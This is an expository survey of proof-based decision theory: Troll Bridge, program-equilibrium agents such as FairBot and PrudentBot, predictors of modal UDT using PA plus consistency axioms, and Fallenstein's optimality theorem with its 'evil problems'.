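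Another reader suggested that the conditional "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" is right only for an observer. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause.

Demski draws a parallel with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by treating it as evidence. In the standard smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency of PA corresponds to the lesion, since at level 0 it leads to both the crossing and the explosion.

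Demski's case is stronger for agents that use probabilities, because they should be able to accept a small risk. One such agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses. If it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, it does not cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

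Suppose that the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, since not crossing yields 0. It must have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent refuses to cross. The agent would give up a gain of 10 to avoid any loss from the explosion, even one of 0.000001, because it is certain that the explosion would happen.

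Experience may not correct the error either. Demski considers an agent that learns from repeated crossings and uses logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences through a kind of betting market. *Troll Bridge* states, without including the proof, that such an agent might cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian argument and stop crossing.

The argument requires the agent to believe whatever it sees proved. If a version of logical induction limits how much the market can bet, the agent may keep doubting a sentence after seeing a proof of it. The step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross" then fails, and the agent may cross safely. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this approach "worryingly unprincipled", because bringing the agent's beliefs closer to logic would improve them but make its decision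 much worse.

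## Two proof-based agents facing each other

When two proof-based agents face each other, both agents' actions can vary between models. Their actions at levels 0 and 1 can then determine whether they really cooperate.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player's payoffs are:

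| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by one whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Barasz and colleagues study a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code, so a program can make its cooperation depend on what the other program does. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of a program equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example is a pair of CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so two that differ by a single symbol defect against each other.

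### FairBot

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. By the rule for □, it cooperates at level n exactly when the opponent cooperates at every level below n. So FairBot always cooperates at level 0, and if the opponent defects at some level, FairBot defects at every higher level. In the comments on *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a 2026 forum post, the author compares possible worlds to successive days and describes FairBot as an unforgiving player that responds to one defection by defecting forever.

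Two FairBots both cooperate at level 0, because every proof search succeeds there. They therefore also cooperate at level 1, and so on at every level, so PA proves that they cooperate, and they do. Their cooperation at level 0 rules out mutual defection, which at first looks just as consistent because each could defect for lack of a proof that the other cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues prove the result with Löb's theorem and credit it to Slepnev. Let a be the sentence that the first FairBot cooperates, and b the sentence that the second does. PA proves □b → a and □a → b, so it proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), and by Löb's theorem it proves a ∧ b. The two programs need not share code or use the same axioms. For example, a FairBot that uses the unsound system PA + □⊥ cooperates with one that uses PA+1. Above level 0, the FairBot with PA + □⊥ checks only what its opponent does at level 0, while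 the one with PA+1 ignores level 0. Both cooperate at level 0, and neither finds a defection at the levels it checks.

FairBot can also defect against an opponent that in reality cooperates with everyone. Suppose the opponent cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. The opponent cooperates in reality but defects at level 0, so FairBot defects at every higher level and in reality.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* offers a definition of fairness that makes the cooperation proof easier. One player *betrays* another if it defects even though PA proves that the other cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does not betray it. For two such players the definitions are a ↔ □(□a → b) and b ↔ □(□b → a), and the proof takes three steps:

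1. Argue inside PA and assume □a. Then □(□b → a), because a conditional follows from its second half. By the definition of b, the second player cooperates.
2. So PA proves □a → b, meaning that the second player does not betray the first.
3. By C1, PA proves □(□a → b). This is the definition of a, so PA proves a. The same argument with the players exchanged gives b.

The proof does not use Löb's theorem, but showing that this player and FairBot are equivalent requires it. They are equivalent because both cooperate up to and including the first level where the opponent defects, and defect at every level above it.

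The new definition comes from James Payor. An earlier post on it, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, compares the two proofs using Kripke frames, which are systems of possible worlds like the trees in Solovay's proof. Refuting the assumption that a fair player defects requires looking two worlds deep with Payor's definition and four with the usual one. Payor's definition therefore shortens the reasoning without changing what the player does.

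### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects at every other level. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can, because its proofs do not depend on level 0.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste. They point out that many things count as CooperateBots in some prisoner's dilemma, including a cold virus that could mutate to make its host sicker but doesn't, and few people would feel obliged to return the favor by infecting their friends. So they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X exactly when both of these hold:

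- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second search checks how the opponent treats a third program. Without some such test, an agent that provably cooperates with FairBot would also cooperate with CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with it at every level, just as CooperateBot does. An agent whose choice depends only on how its opponent treats it must therefore act the same way toward both.

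The table compares PrudentBot with a weaker variant that uses PA for both searches:

| Level | PrudentBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against a copy | Weaker variant against a copy | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | D | C |
| 2 and above, or none | D | C | D | D |

Like FairBot, PrudentBot and the weaker variant cooperate with DefectBot at level 0. The variant needs a PA proof that its copy defects against DefectBot. From level 1 on there is no such proof, so the variant defects against its copy. PrudentBot's second search excludes level 0 and always succeeds against a copy. Only the first search matters, so two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots. PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot. According to *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, this pair is a strong Nash equilibrium,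 in which neither one player nor both together could do better by submitting other modal agents.

The second search has to use a stronger system than the first. If both used PA+1, the agent would cooperate with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, so PA+1 could not prove that the agent defects against it.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* runs into the same difficulty in its comments, with a proposed PrudentBot that needs no third program and uses only PA. The agent cooperates exactly when PA proves both "if PA proves that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if PA proves that I defect, my opponent defects". At level 0 PA proves everything, so the first sentence is true there only if the opponent cooperates, and the second only if it defects. At any higher level PA therefore cannot prove both, and the agent really defects against everyone, including its own copy. Its author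 noticed the problem after trying to prove that a fair player defects against DefectBot, which turned out to require the assumption that PA is consistent, and concluded that the problem seemed fatal to the proposal.

PA+1 is not always strong enough for PrudentBot's second search. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with its own copy and no opponent can exploit it, but PrudentBot defects against it. Against DefectBot, the agent cooperates at levels 0 and 1, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its second search would cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues recommend a much stronger system for this search because it lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without becoming exploitable.

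But some opponents defeat every such choice. WaitFairBot_K defects at levels 0 to K. At each level n above K, it cooperates exactly when its opponent cooperates at all levels from K to n−1. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K if K is large enough. They left out their proof because it was too long, but the levels give a short one:

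1. The agent really defects against DefectBot, so it does so at every level from some point on. Choose K beyond that point.
2. Up to level K, WaitFairBot_K treats everyone as DefectBot does. The agent's action depends only on lower levels, so it defects at level K.
3. WaitFairBot_K considers level K at every higher level, so it never cooperates. The agent continues to treat it like DefectBot and really defects.

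### Searches with a length limit

A real program can search only finitely many proofs. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot that considers only proofs of length at most k. If k is large enough, two DupocBots cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises the theory of such agents in Lean. Its results are all machine-checked theorems, though some are conditional on open questions about proof length.

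DupocBot always halts, so it acts the same way in every model of PA. PA can prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot by checking every proof of length at most k, although the resulting proof may be much longer than k. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggested that a PrudentBot with a suitable length limit on each search might therefore not need PA+1.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled how DupocBot fares against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If both searches are unlimited, both agents find their proofs at level 0, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At every higher level, DupocBot defects because CupodBot defected at level 0, and CupodBot cooperates because DupocBot cooperated there. DupocBot therefore exploits CupodBot in reality.

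The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions an approach in which programs simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Its supporters consider this approach more robust and less mind-bending. The simulations need a way to stop, because two programs that each fully simulate the other never finish.

### Two agents with the chicken rule

FairBot and PrudentBot have cooperation built into their definitions. An agent that only tries to get a high payoff can cooperate too, but whether it does may depend on the order in which it checks its actions. One such agent is a variant of Slepnev's 2011 agent that looks for minimum payoffs. If the chicken rule doesn't trigger, it finds, for each action a, the highest u such that PA proves "A = a → U ≥ u", and takes the action with the highest u.

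The chicken rule makes the agent take one action at level 0 and the other at level 1. From level 2 on, the u that it finds for an action is the lowest payoff it gets from that action at any lower level. If two such agents both check "cooperate" first, the result is:

| Level | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C | C | 2, 2 |
| 1 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 2 and above, or none | C | C | 2, 2 |

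At level 2, each agent can prove that it will get at least 2 if it cooperates and at least 1 if it defects. Both cooperate, which keeps these amounts the same at higher levels, so they really cooperate. They also cooperate if both check "defect" first, because this only swaps the first two rows.

Now suppose that the first agent checks "cooperate" first and the second checks "defect" first:

| Level | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs |
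| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C | D | 0, 3 |
| 1 | D | C | 3, 0 |
| 2 and above, or none | D | D | 1, 1 |

At level 2, each agent can prove that it gets at least 3 by defecting, but only at least 0 by cooperating. Both therefore defect and get 1. From level 3 on, each can prove only that it gets at least 1 by defecting, which is still more than 0. They really defect, even though the two programs differ only in the order of a check that never takes effect in reality.

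Agents with matching orders effectively compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, while agents with opposite orders each compare being exploited with exploiting the other. Both comparisons come entirely from levels 0 and 1, where the chicken rule determines the actions regardless of payoffs.

FairBot can't cooperate with a chicken-rule agent in either order. The agent defects at level 0 or level 1, so PA does not prove that the agent cooperates, and FairBot really defects. PrudentBot also defects, since it needs the same proof.

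### Attempts to remove the dependence on order

The original agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* looks for an exact payoff instead of a minimum. Two such agents cooperate if they use the same order. A LessWrong post raised the problem of differing orders for these agents, arguing that if the orders are opposite, the agents' mismatch in a model where PA is inconsistent limits what they can prove, and one of them gives up. The calculation confirms this limit and shows that both agents give up. Up to level 2, their actions and payoffs match those in the second table. By then, each agent has received 3 for defecting at one level and 1 at another, so from level 3 on neither can prove an exact payoff for defecting.

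The agent's designer replied that the original claim covered only identical players. For other players, one would first have to decide how different they are allowed to be, perhaps by designing a family of agents in which every pair cooperates.

Other commenters tried to change the agent. One wanted to drop the chicken rule and build on earlier designs that avoided an oracle, such as the algorithm in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, which is meant to find the right answer given enough computing time. To avoid an arbitrary time limit, the commenter imagined a stronger oracle that reports the final output of a program that may revise its answer. The agent would use this oracle to search all theorems of the form "A = a → U ≥ u" and take the action with the highest u, or return an error if no highest u existed.

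A reply showed that this agent always returns an error. If PA proves this, it also proves that the agent takes no action, and therefore proves "A = a → U ≥ u" for every a and u. Then no u is highest, so the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent returns an error, so it does.

One could limit u to the four possible payoffs, but this brings back the dependence on order. At level 0 PA proves a payoff of at least 3 for both actions, so the agent needs a rule for ties. If both agents break ties in favor of cooperating, they cooperate at level 0, defect at level 1 and cooperate from level 2 on. If one breaks ties in favor of cooperating and the other in favor of defecting, they get the following:

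| Level | Ties go to C | Ties go to D | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C | D | 0, 3 |
| 1 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 2 | D | C | 3, 0 |
| 3 and above, or none | D | D | 1, 1 |

Another proposal was to replace the fixed order of actions with the version of the chicken rule that acts on the first proof it finds. But two agents might go through the theorems in different orders. A reply accepted the proposal for cases where PA can prove that both agents' searches always select the same action. Otherwise there is a model in which they select different actions. If an agent cooperates and its opponent defects in even one model, the agent can't prove a payoff above 0 for cooperating. It can always prove a payoff of at least 1 for defecting, so it actually defects.

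The same commenter argued that no version could avoid the problem, because there is always a model in which PA proves everything, and what the agent can prove depends on what happens in that model. Using a stronger system does not help either, because if both agents use PA+k throughout, opposite orders produce the same mismatch at levels k and k+1.

### Low levels as signals

Players can also use the low levels to coordinate. Suppose one player tosses a coin to choose between CooperateBot and the agent that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. Both really cooperate, but of the two, FairBot cooperates only with CooperateBot. The other player can submit FairBot to match the coin without seeing it. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* generalises this to any number of players and actions. One player picks an agent at random, and that agent's actions at low levels encode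 what everyone should do, which the other players' agents decode and follow. Players who choose their agents independently can thus produce any joint probability distribution over their actions, though some of them might do better by submitting an agent that ignores the code.

The post also shows that some games have no stable choice of modal agents. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A modal agent's action stops changing at some level, whatever its opponent does. An opponent can therefore choose at each level the action that would have won at the level below, and it wins once the modal agent has settled on an action. This opponent is not a modal agent, because it keeps adjusting forever, but a modal agent can do the same up to any fixed level and then keep its last choice. For any finite set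 of modal agents, some modal agent of this kind beats them all. If a player picks a modal agent at random, some finite set contains the chosen agent with probability as close to 1 as one likes, so the other player can win almost every time. Since both players can do this, the game has no equilibrium.

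## How strong a predictor must be

PrudentBot has to predict another agent, and it uses PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Many other decision problems also contain a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the content of a box depends on what a predictor concludes about the agent. If the predictor searches for proofs in PA+M, the number M it needs depends on the levels at which the agent's action changes.

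### What PA+M can prove about an agent

PA+M proves the same sentences as PA + ¬□^M⊥, and ¬□^M⊥ is true in models at level M or higher and in models without a level. By the completeness theorem, PA+M therefore proves "A = a" exactly when the agent takes a in all of these models. If the agent and its problem are modal, we can ignore the models without a level, because the agent acts the same way in them as it does at all sufficiently high levels.

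The predictor succeeds if and only if the agent takes its real action at level M and every higher level. The agent's actions below level M make no difference. Since PA+M is sound, the predictor never proves that the agent takes an action other than its real one, so it can fail only by failing to prove which action the agent takes.

Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule really takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem, whichever action it checks first. If it checks the five first, it takes the five at level 0 and the ten everywhere else, so PA+1 is enough to predict it. If it checks the ten first, it takes the ten at level 0, the five at level 1 and the ten from then on, so the predictor needs PA+2.

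### Escalating modal UDT and LaVictoire's conjecture

Ordinary modal UDT uses the same system for all its searches. A later search therefore cannot use the fact that an earlier one failed, since a proof that PA does not prove something would also be a proof that PA is consistent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a variant, escalating modal UDT, that moves to the next stronger system whenever a search fails. With actions a and b and outcomes 10, 5 and 0, it makes up to six searches:

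```
Search 0:  does PA   prove "A = a → U = 10"?
Search 1:  does PA+1 prove "A = b → U = 10"?
Search 2:  does PA+2 prove "A = a → U = 5"?
Search 3:  does PA+3 prove "A = b → U = 5"?
Search 4:  does PA+4 prove "A = a → U = 0"?
Search 5:  does PA+5 prove "A = b → U = 0"?
```

The agent takes the action in the first sentence for which the answer is yes.

A comment on the post says the advantage is that later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed, which is only partly true. If m is the lowest level at which a sentence φ is false, then □φ is true up to level m and false above it. Proving that PA does not prove φ therefore requires PA+(m+1), so PA+1 can prove this only if φ is false at level 0.

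Patrick LaVictoire had made a conjecture about worlds in which the outcome is a simple function of the agent's action and of which actions PA+M proves that the agent takes. If M is larger than the number of searches, the conjecture says, then:

1. The predictor is right, meaning that PA+M proves "A = a" if the agent takes a.
2. The agent takes the action that is best given that the predictor is right. To find this action, one compares what a pays when PA+M proves "A = a" with what b pays when PA+M proves "A = b".

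The condition on M is natural, because it would be sufficient if the world contained no predictor and each action paid a fixed amount that PA could prove. At level n, PA+n is inconsistent, so search n succeeds there and the agent stops at search n or earlier. Suppose the agent stops at the same search at two neighboring levels. The sentence it found must then be true at the lower level, where the agent took the action in question, so the sentence gives the action's real payoff. That search therefore succeeds at every level. The earlier searches failed, so they also fail at every higher level, and the agent has settled on that search. Until it settles, the agent stops at a later search at each new level. With six searches it has settled by level 5, and PA+5 predicts it.

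The post refutes both parts of the conjecture with M = 100. Its two examples work for any M that the conjecture covers.

### A reward for defying the prediction

In the first example, the agent gets 10 if it takes a although PA+M proves that it takes b:

```
if A = a:
    if PA+M proves "A = b", then U = 10
    otherwise U = 0
if A = b:
    U = 5
```

In reality the agent takes b, because its first three searches fail:

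- Search 0 succeeds only if PA proves "if A = a, then PA+M proves A = b". The agent would then take a, so PA+M really would prove A = b, which would be false. But PA+M is sound.
- Search 1 succeeds only if PA+1 proves A ≠ b, since b always pays 5. The agent would then take b, and PA+1 would be unsound.
- Search 2 fails for the same reason, with a in place of b, since a never pays 5.
- Search 3 succeeds, because "A = b → U = 5" follows from the world's code.

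The post uses a model of level M to show that PA+M cannot prove that the agent takes b. In this model, PA+M is inconsistent, so it proves A = b. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that PA+M proves A = b, and therefore proves "A = a → U = 10". Search 0 succeeds and the agent takes a. Since PA+M's axioms are all true in this model but A = b is false, PA+M does not prove A = b, and the predictor fails.

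The level-by-level calculation gives the whole picture:

| Level | Does PA+M prove A = b? | First search that succeeds | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to M | yes | 0 | a | 10 |
| M+1 | no | 0 | a | 0 |
| M+2 | no | 1 | b | 5 |
| M+3 and above, or none | no | 3 | b | 5 |

Up to level M, the predictor "proves" everything, so a yields 10. At level M+1, the predictor's search fails because any proof it found would have to be right about level M, where the agent took a. So a yields nothing at level M+1, but the agent still takes it, because search 0 depends only on the levels below. The agent's search fails only at level M+2, because a yields nothing at level M+1. PA+(M+2) is the weakest system in the series that proves A = b.

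The escalation doesn't cause this failure. Ordinary modal UDT, which uses PA for all six searches, takes the same actions as the escalating agent at every level. The order in which the agent tries the actions doesn't matter much either. If the escalating agent tries b before a, it takes b at level 0, but its behavior from level 1 on is unchanged.

The agent itself makes no mistake here. Given that the predictor is right, a yields 0 and b yields 5, so the second part of the conjecture holds in this example.

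### A penalty for defying the prediction

The second example swaps the 10 and the 0:

```
if A = a:
    if PA+M proves "A = b", then U = 0
    otherwise U = 10
if A = b:
    U = 5
```

With only two actions, proving A = b is the same as proving A ≠ a, so this is Fallenstein's penalty problem with PA+M in place of PA. Now the predictor is right and the agent chooses badly:

| Level | Does PA+M prove A = b? | First search that succeeds | Action | Outcome |
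| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | yes | 0 | a | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | b | 5 |
| 2 | yes | 2 | a | 0 |
| 3 and above, or none | yes | 3 | b | 5 |

When the predictor is right, taking a yields 10 and taking b yields 5. The agent takes b at every level from 3 on, so PA+M proves that it does, and the agent gets 5. An agent that always takes a gets 10, because PA+M is sound and so does not prove that this agent takes b. The second part of the conjecture is therefore false.

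The post says search 0 fails because PA cannot prove PA+100 consistent. This is correct but leaves out a step. If PA proved "A = a → U = 10", the agent would take a, and PA could prove that too. PA would then prove U = 10, and hence that PA+M does not prove A = b. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so PA would have proved PA+M consistent.

As in Fallenstein's original problem, trying b first doesn't help the agent, but starting with a stronger system does if the agent tries a first. If search 0 uses PA+(M+1), the agent takes a at every level and really gets 10. However, it fails again on a new problem with a stronger predictor.

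### Why no fixed k is enough

For every modal agent in a modal problem, some PA+k predicts what the agent does, because the sentence "A = a" is equivalent to a letterless formula, and every letterless formula has its real truth value from some level on. A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* calls this a folk theorem, then still in an unpublished draft, but adds that it was already in George Boolos's textbook on provability logic.

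We can also calculate a sufficient k by counting the different boxes in the definitions. The problem that rewards defiance has M+7 of them, with one for each of the six searches, one for the predictor, and M nested boxes for the axiom of PA+M. So PA+(M+7) can predict the agent, although PA+(M+2) is enough.

No single k works for every problem because, for any k, PA+k fails in the version of the problem where M = k. An outside observer who uses PA+(k+2) can predict the agent there. But if we replace PA+k with PA+(k+2) in the world's code, the agent settles two levels later and the new predictor fails too.

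The ability to predict is also what an agent needs to do well on extensional problems. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a suggestion of Paul Christiano's: modal UDT does at least as well as a rival if its proof system can prove the rival's action and outcome. If the rival takes action i and gets outcome j, then in an extensional problem anyone who takes i gets j. The system can therefore prove "if I take i, I get j", and modal UDT stops at this sentence unless it has already found a proof that some action gets an outcome at least as good. By the folk theorem, a strong enough consistency axiom always lets the system prove the rival's action and outcome.

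This result does not cover the penalty problem because that problem is not extensional. PA+(M+1) proves that an agent that always takes a gets 10, but that does not show what a different agent would get by taking a.

### A predictor that has all the true Π₁ sentences

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* ends by proposing a predictor that always works. It would use PA+Π₁, which is PA together with all true Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence says that every number has a certain property that a program can check for any given number. "No number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1" is an example. If a Π₁ sentence is false, some number lacks the property, and PA proves the sentence's negation by checking that number.

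These axioms are enough because of how a modal agent chooses. Its action depends only on the answers to finitely many questions of the form "does PA+k prove φ?":

- If the answer is yes, PA can prove that it is yes by checking the proof.
- If the answer is no, then "no number encodes a PA+k proof of φ" is a true Π₁ sentence, so the predictor has it as an axiom.

The predictor can therefore prove every answer and work out the action. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a later post about Newcomb's problem, relies on the same fact when it states that the sentences "A() = 1" and "A() = 2" are propositional combinations of Π₁ statements.

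The argument works whatever φ is about, so it still works if the world's code refers to the predictor itself. If PA+Π₁ replaces PA+M in the problem that rewards defiance, searches 0, 1 and 2 still fail in reality, and the predictor has an axiom for each failure. Search 3 succeeds, and PA proves that it does. PA+Π₁ therefore proves A = b, so the first part of LaVictoire's conjecture holds for this predictor.

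One might hope to manage with fewer axioms. The combined axioms of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on are enough to predict every modal agent in every modal problem, and a program can list them. But this combined system fails once we make it the predictor in the problem that rewards defiance. The post's argument extends to any sound system T that includes PA and has axioms that a program can list:

1. The agent really takes b, for the same reasons as before.
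2. By the second incompleteness theorem, which applies to T as well, T has a model in which T is inconsistent.
3. In that model T proves A = b. A program that lists T's proofs eventually finds this one, so PA proves that T proves A = b. It follows that PA proves "A = a → U = 10".
4. Search 0 therefore succeeds and the agent takes a. Since this happens in a model of T, T does not prove A = b.

PA+Π₁ avoids this result because no program can list its axioms, so the third step does not apply. PA cannot check a proof that uses an arbitrary true Π₁ sentence as an axiom, because PA may be unable to prove that sentence.

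For the same reason, PA+Π₁ is a much less realistic predictor than PA+M. The agents have a halting oracle, which they can use to recognize a true Π₁ sentence by checking that the search for a counterexample never ends. But finding out whether PA+Π₁ proves a statement requires searching all the proofs that use true Π₁ sentences as axioms, and that search may never end either. The predictor therefore needs a second-level oracle, which determines whether a program that uses a halting oracle will ever halt.

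### Whether the agent can trust the predictor

A predictor that is always right doesn't make the second part of the conjecture true. Put PA+Π₁ into the penalty problem, so that a pays 0 if PA+Π₁ proves A = b and 10 otherwise, and let the agent's search 0 use PA+k for any k we like. Consider a model of level k:

1. PA+k is inconsistent in the model, so search 0 succeeds and the agent takes a.
2. The sentence ¬□^k⊥ is true in the model. For k = 0 it adds nothing to PA, and for larger k it is a Π₁ sentence. Either way, what the model counts as PA+Π₁ includes PA+k.
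3. PA+Π₁ is therefore inconsistent in the model too. It proves A = b, and a pays 0.

The model satisfies the axioms of PA+k, so PA+k does not prove "A = a → U = 10". Search 0 fails in reality, and the agent takes b and gets 5, while an agent that always takes a gets 10. Against PA+M the agent could succeed by starting with PA+(M+1), but against PA+Π₁ no system in the series is strong enough.

The agent needs a system that can prove the predictor sound. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can do this for a predictor that uses PA+Π₁. If search 0 uses ZFC, it finds a short proof: the predictor proves only truths, so if the agent takes a, the predictor does not prove A = b, and a yields 10. The agent therefore takes a and gets 10.

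*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes two versions of Newcomb's problem. In both, one side has more computing power, and the other has axioms strong enough to prove the first side's system sound. Each side can then predict the other, using a different method.

In one version, the predictor has the second-level oracle for PA+Π₁, and the agent is a modal UDT agent that uses ZFC. ZFC proves that the predictor will be right. The agent finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, and no proof that taking both boxes pays $1,000,000. It then finds a proof that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000, so it takes only that box.

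*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* also considers the reverse case, in which the agent has the oracle for PA+Π₁ and the predictor uses ZFC. The agent can prove what the predictor has predicted. If the predictor has predicted one-boxing, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the predictor has predicted two-boxing, the agent can prove that taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing, so it also takes both. ZFC proves that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the second box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

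## Problems that reward an action for being provable

In Newcomb's problem, the payment depends on both what the agent does and what a predictor concludes about it. A problem is extensional if the payment depends only on the agent's action, and modal UDT can do as well as any agent on such a problem if its proof system is strong enough. When the payment depends only on the predictor's conclusion, an action earns money just for being provable, and there are pairs of very simple problems of this kind where no modal agent can win both.

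### When only the action counts

We need to separate an agent's instructions from the problem it faces to ask how the same agent does on several problems. Benja Fallenstein defined a modal decision theory as a list of formulas, one for each action, with gaps where the outcomes go. Every gap is inside a □, so the theory's choice of action depends on a problem only through what is provable about its outcomes. If we combine these formulas with a problem's formulas for its outcomes, the fixed-point theorem gives one action and one outcome. Modal UDT with a given search order is a modal decision theory, and so is the instruction "always take action 1".

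Fallenstein's optimality theorem says that for every provably extensional problem there is a k such that modal UDT with PA+k gets the best outcome that any agent can get. It grew out of a result about proofs of limited length that Fallenstein had found with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares. The first version did not use PA+k. It added an axiom to PA that listed what each action really yields, which comes close to giving the agent the answer. According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that a strong enough consistency axiom does the same job for every problem. With levels, the proof is short:

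1. In an extensional problem, every agent that takes action i at a given level gets the same outcome there. A letterless formula expresses which outcome this is, so from some level on it is the real one. Choose k so high that this holds for all the actions from level k on.
2. Let u be the best outcome that any action really yields, and let i be an action that yields it. "A = i → U = u" is true at level k and at every higher level, so PA+k proves it. Modal UDT stops at this sentence at the latest.
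3. If modal UDT stops earlier, it has found a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good as u. It takes that action, and because PA+k is sound, it really gets that outcome.

For example, modal UDT with PA got nothing when action 1 paid $10 if PA was consistent and action 2 paid $10 if PA was inconsistent. Both payments have their real values from level 1 on, so modal UDT with PA+1 takes action 1 and gets the $10. According to the same comment, Fallenstein also checked the theorem for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

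### Evil problems

The theorem lets k depend on the problem, and it has to. A LessWrong user, drnickbone, had argued in words that every decision theory fails on some fair problem that a simple rival solves. Fallenstein turned the argument into a construction in provability logic. Take any modal decision theory T with two actions, and let B be the action that T takes in the following problem:

> The agent gets $10 if its action differs from B, and nothing if it is the same.

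The definition of B is circular, but T refers to outcomes only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem gives a solution. B is the same whoever the player is, and the problem only compares the player's action with B, so the problem is extensional. When T plays, its action is B, so it gets nothing. An agent that always takes the other action gets $10.

If T is modal UDT with PA and tries action 1 first, its behavior on its own evil problem is:

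| Level | First sentence that PA proves | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A = 2 → U = 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and above, or none | A = 1 → U = 0 | 1 | 0 |

From level 2 on, B is action 1, so PA+2 can prove that action 2 pays $10. Modal UDT with PA+2 therefore takes action 2 and wins. But every version of modal UDT, including this one, has its own evil problem. For each extensional problem, modal UDT with PA+k succeeds for some k, but no single k works for all of them.

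One reader of Fallenstein's post thought that the evil problems rely on a computational trick. A rival that works out what T does and then does the opposite has to compute for longer than T, so it unsurprisingly does better, and T would do equally well if given the answer. This objection fits the example, where two more consistency axioms were enough. It is less convincing for the rival that always takes action 2, which doesn't compute anything. That rival wins because action 2 happens to be right here, and it would lose if we exchanged the two actions.

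Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, makes a similar argument without provability logic. An agent can take one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if a certain decision theory, XDT, permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. If XDT permits only one of the boxes, a theory that recommends the other earns $1,000 more. If XDT permits both, a theory that always takes the transparent box never does worse than XDT and may do better.

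Skalse points out that one can fill the boxes without knowing which theory the agent follows, and that the payment depends only on its choice, which counts against calling the problem unfair. Another response is that followers of XDT and of its rival face different problems, because if they know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about how their choice is related to the contents of the box. A drawback of this response is that it also implies that causal and evidential decision theorists who know their own theories face different problems when both are given Newcomb's boxes.

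One can also say that XDT is right to take the $1,000, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. Modal UDT with PA also takes the $1,000 in its own version of the problem, whichever box it tries first. Skalse worries that, on this defense, the rival isn't wrong to take the opaque box either, so the right choice seems to depend on which theory one follows. Fallenstein's logical counterfactuals have the same feature.

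### LaVictoire's pair

In an evil problem the winning action is hard for one particular agent to find. Patrick LaVictoire found two problems in which the winning action is obvious and every modal decision theory still fails at least once. The agent has two actions:

- Problem 1 pays $10 if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and nothing otherwise.
- Problem 2 pays $10 if PA proves that the agent takes action 2, and nothing otherwise.

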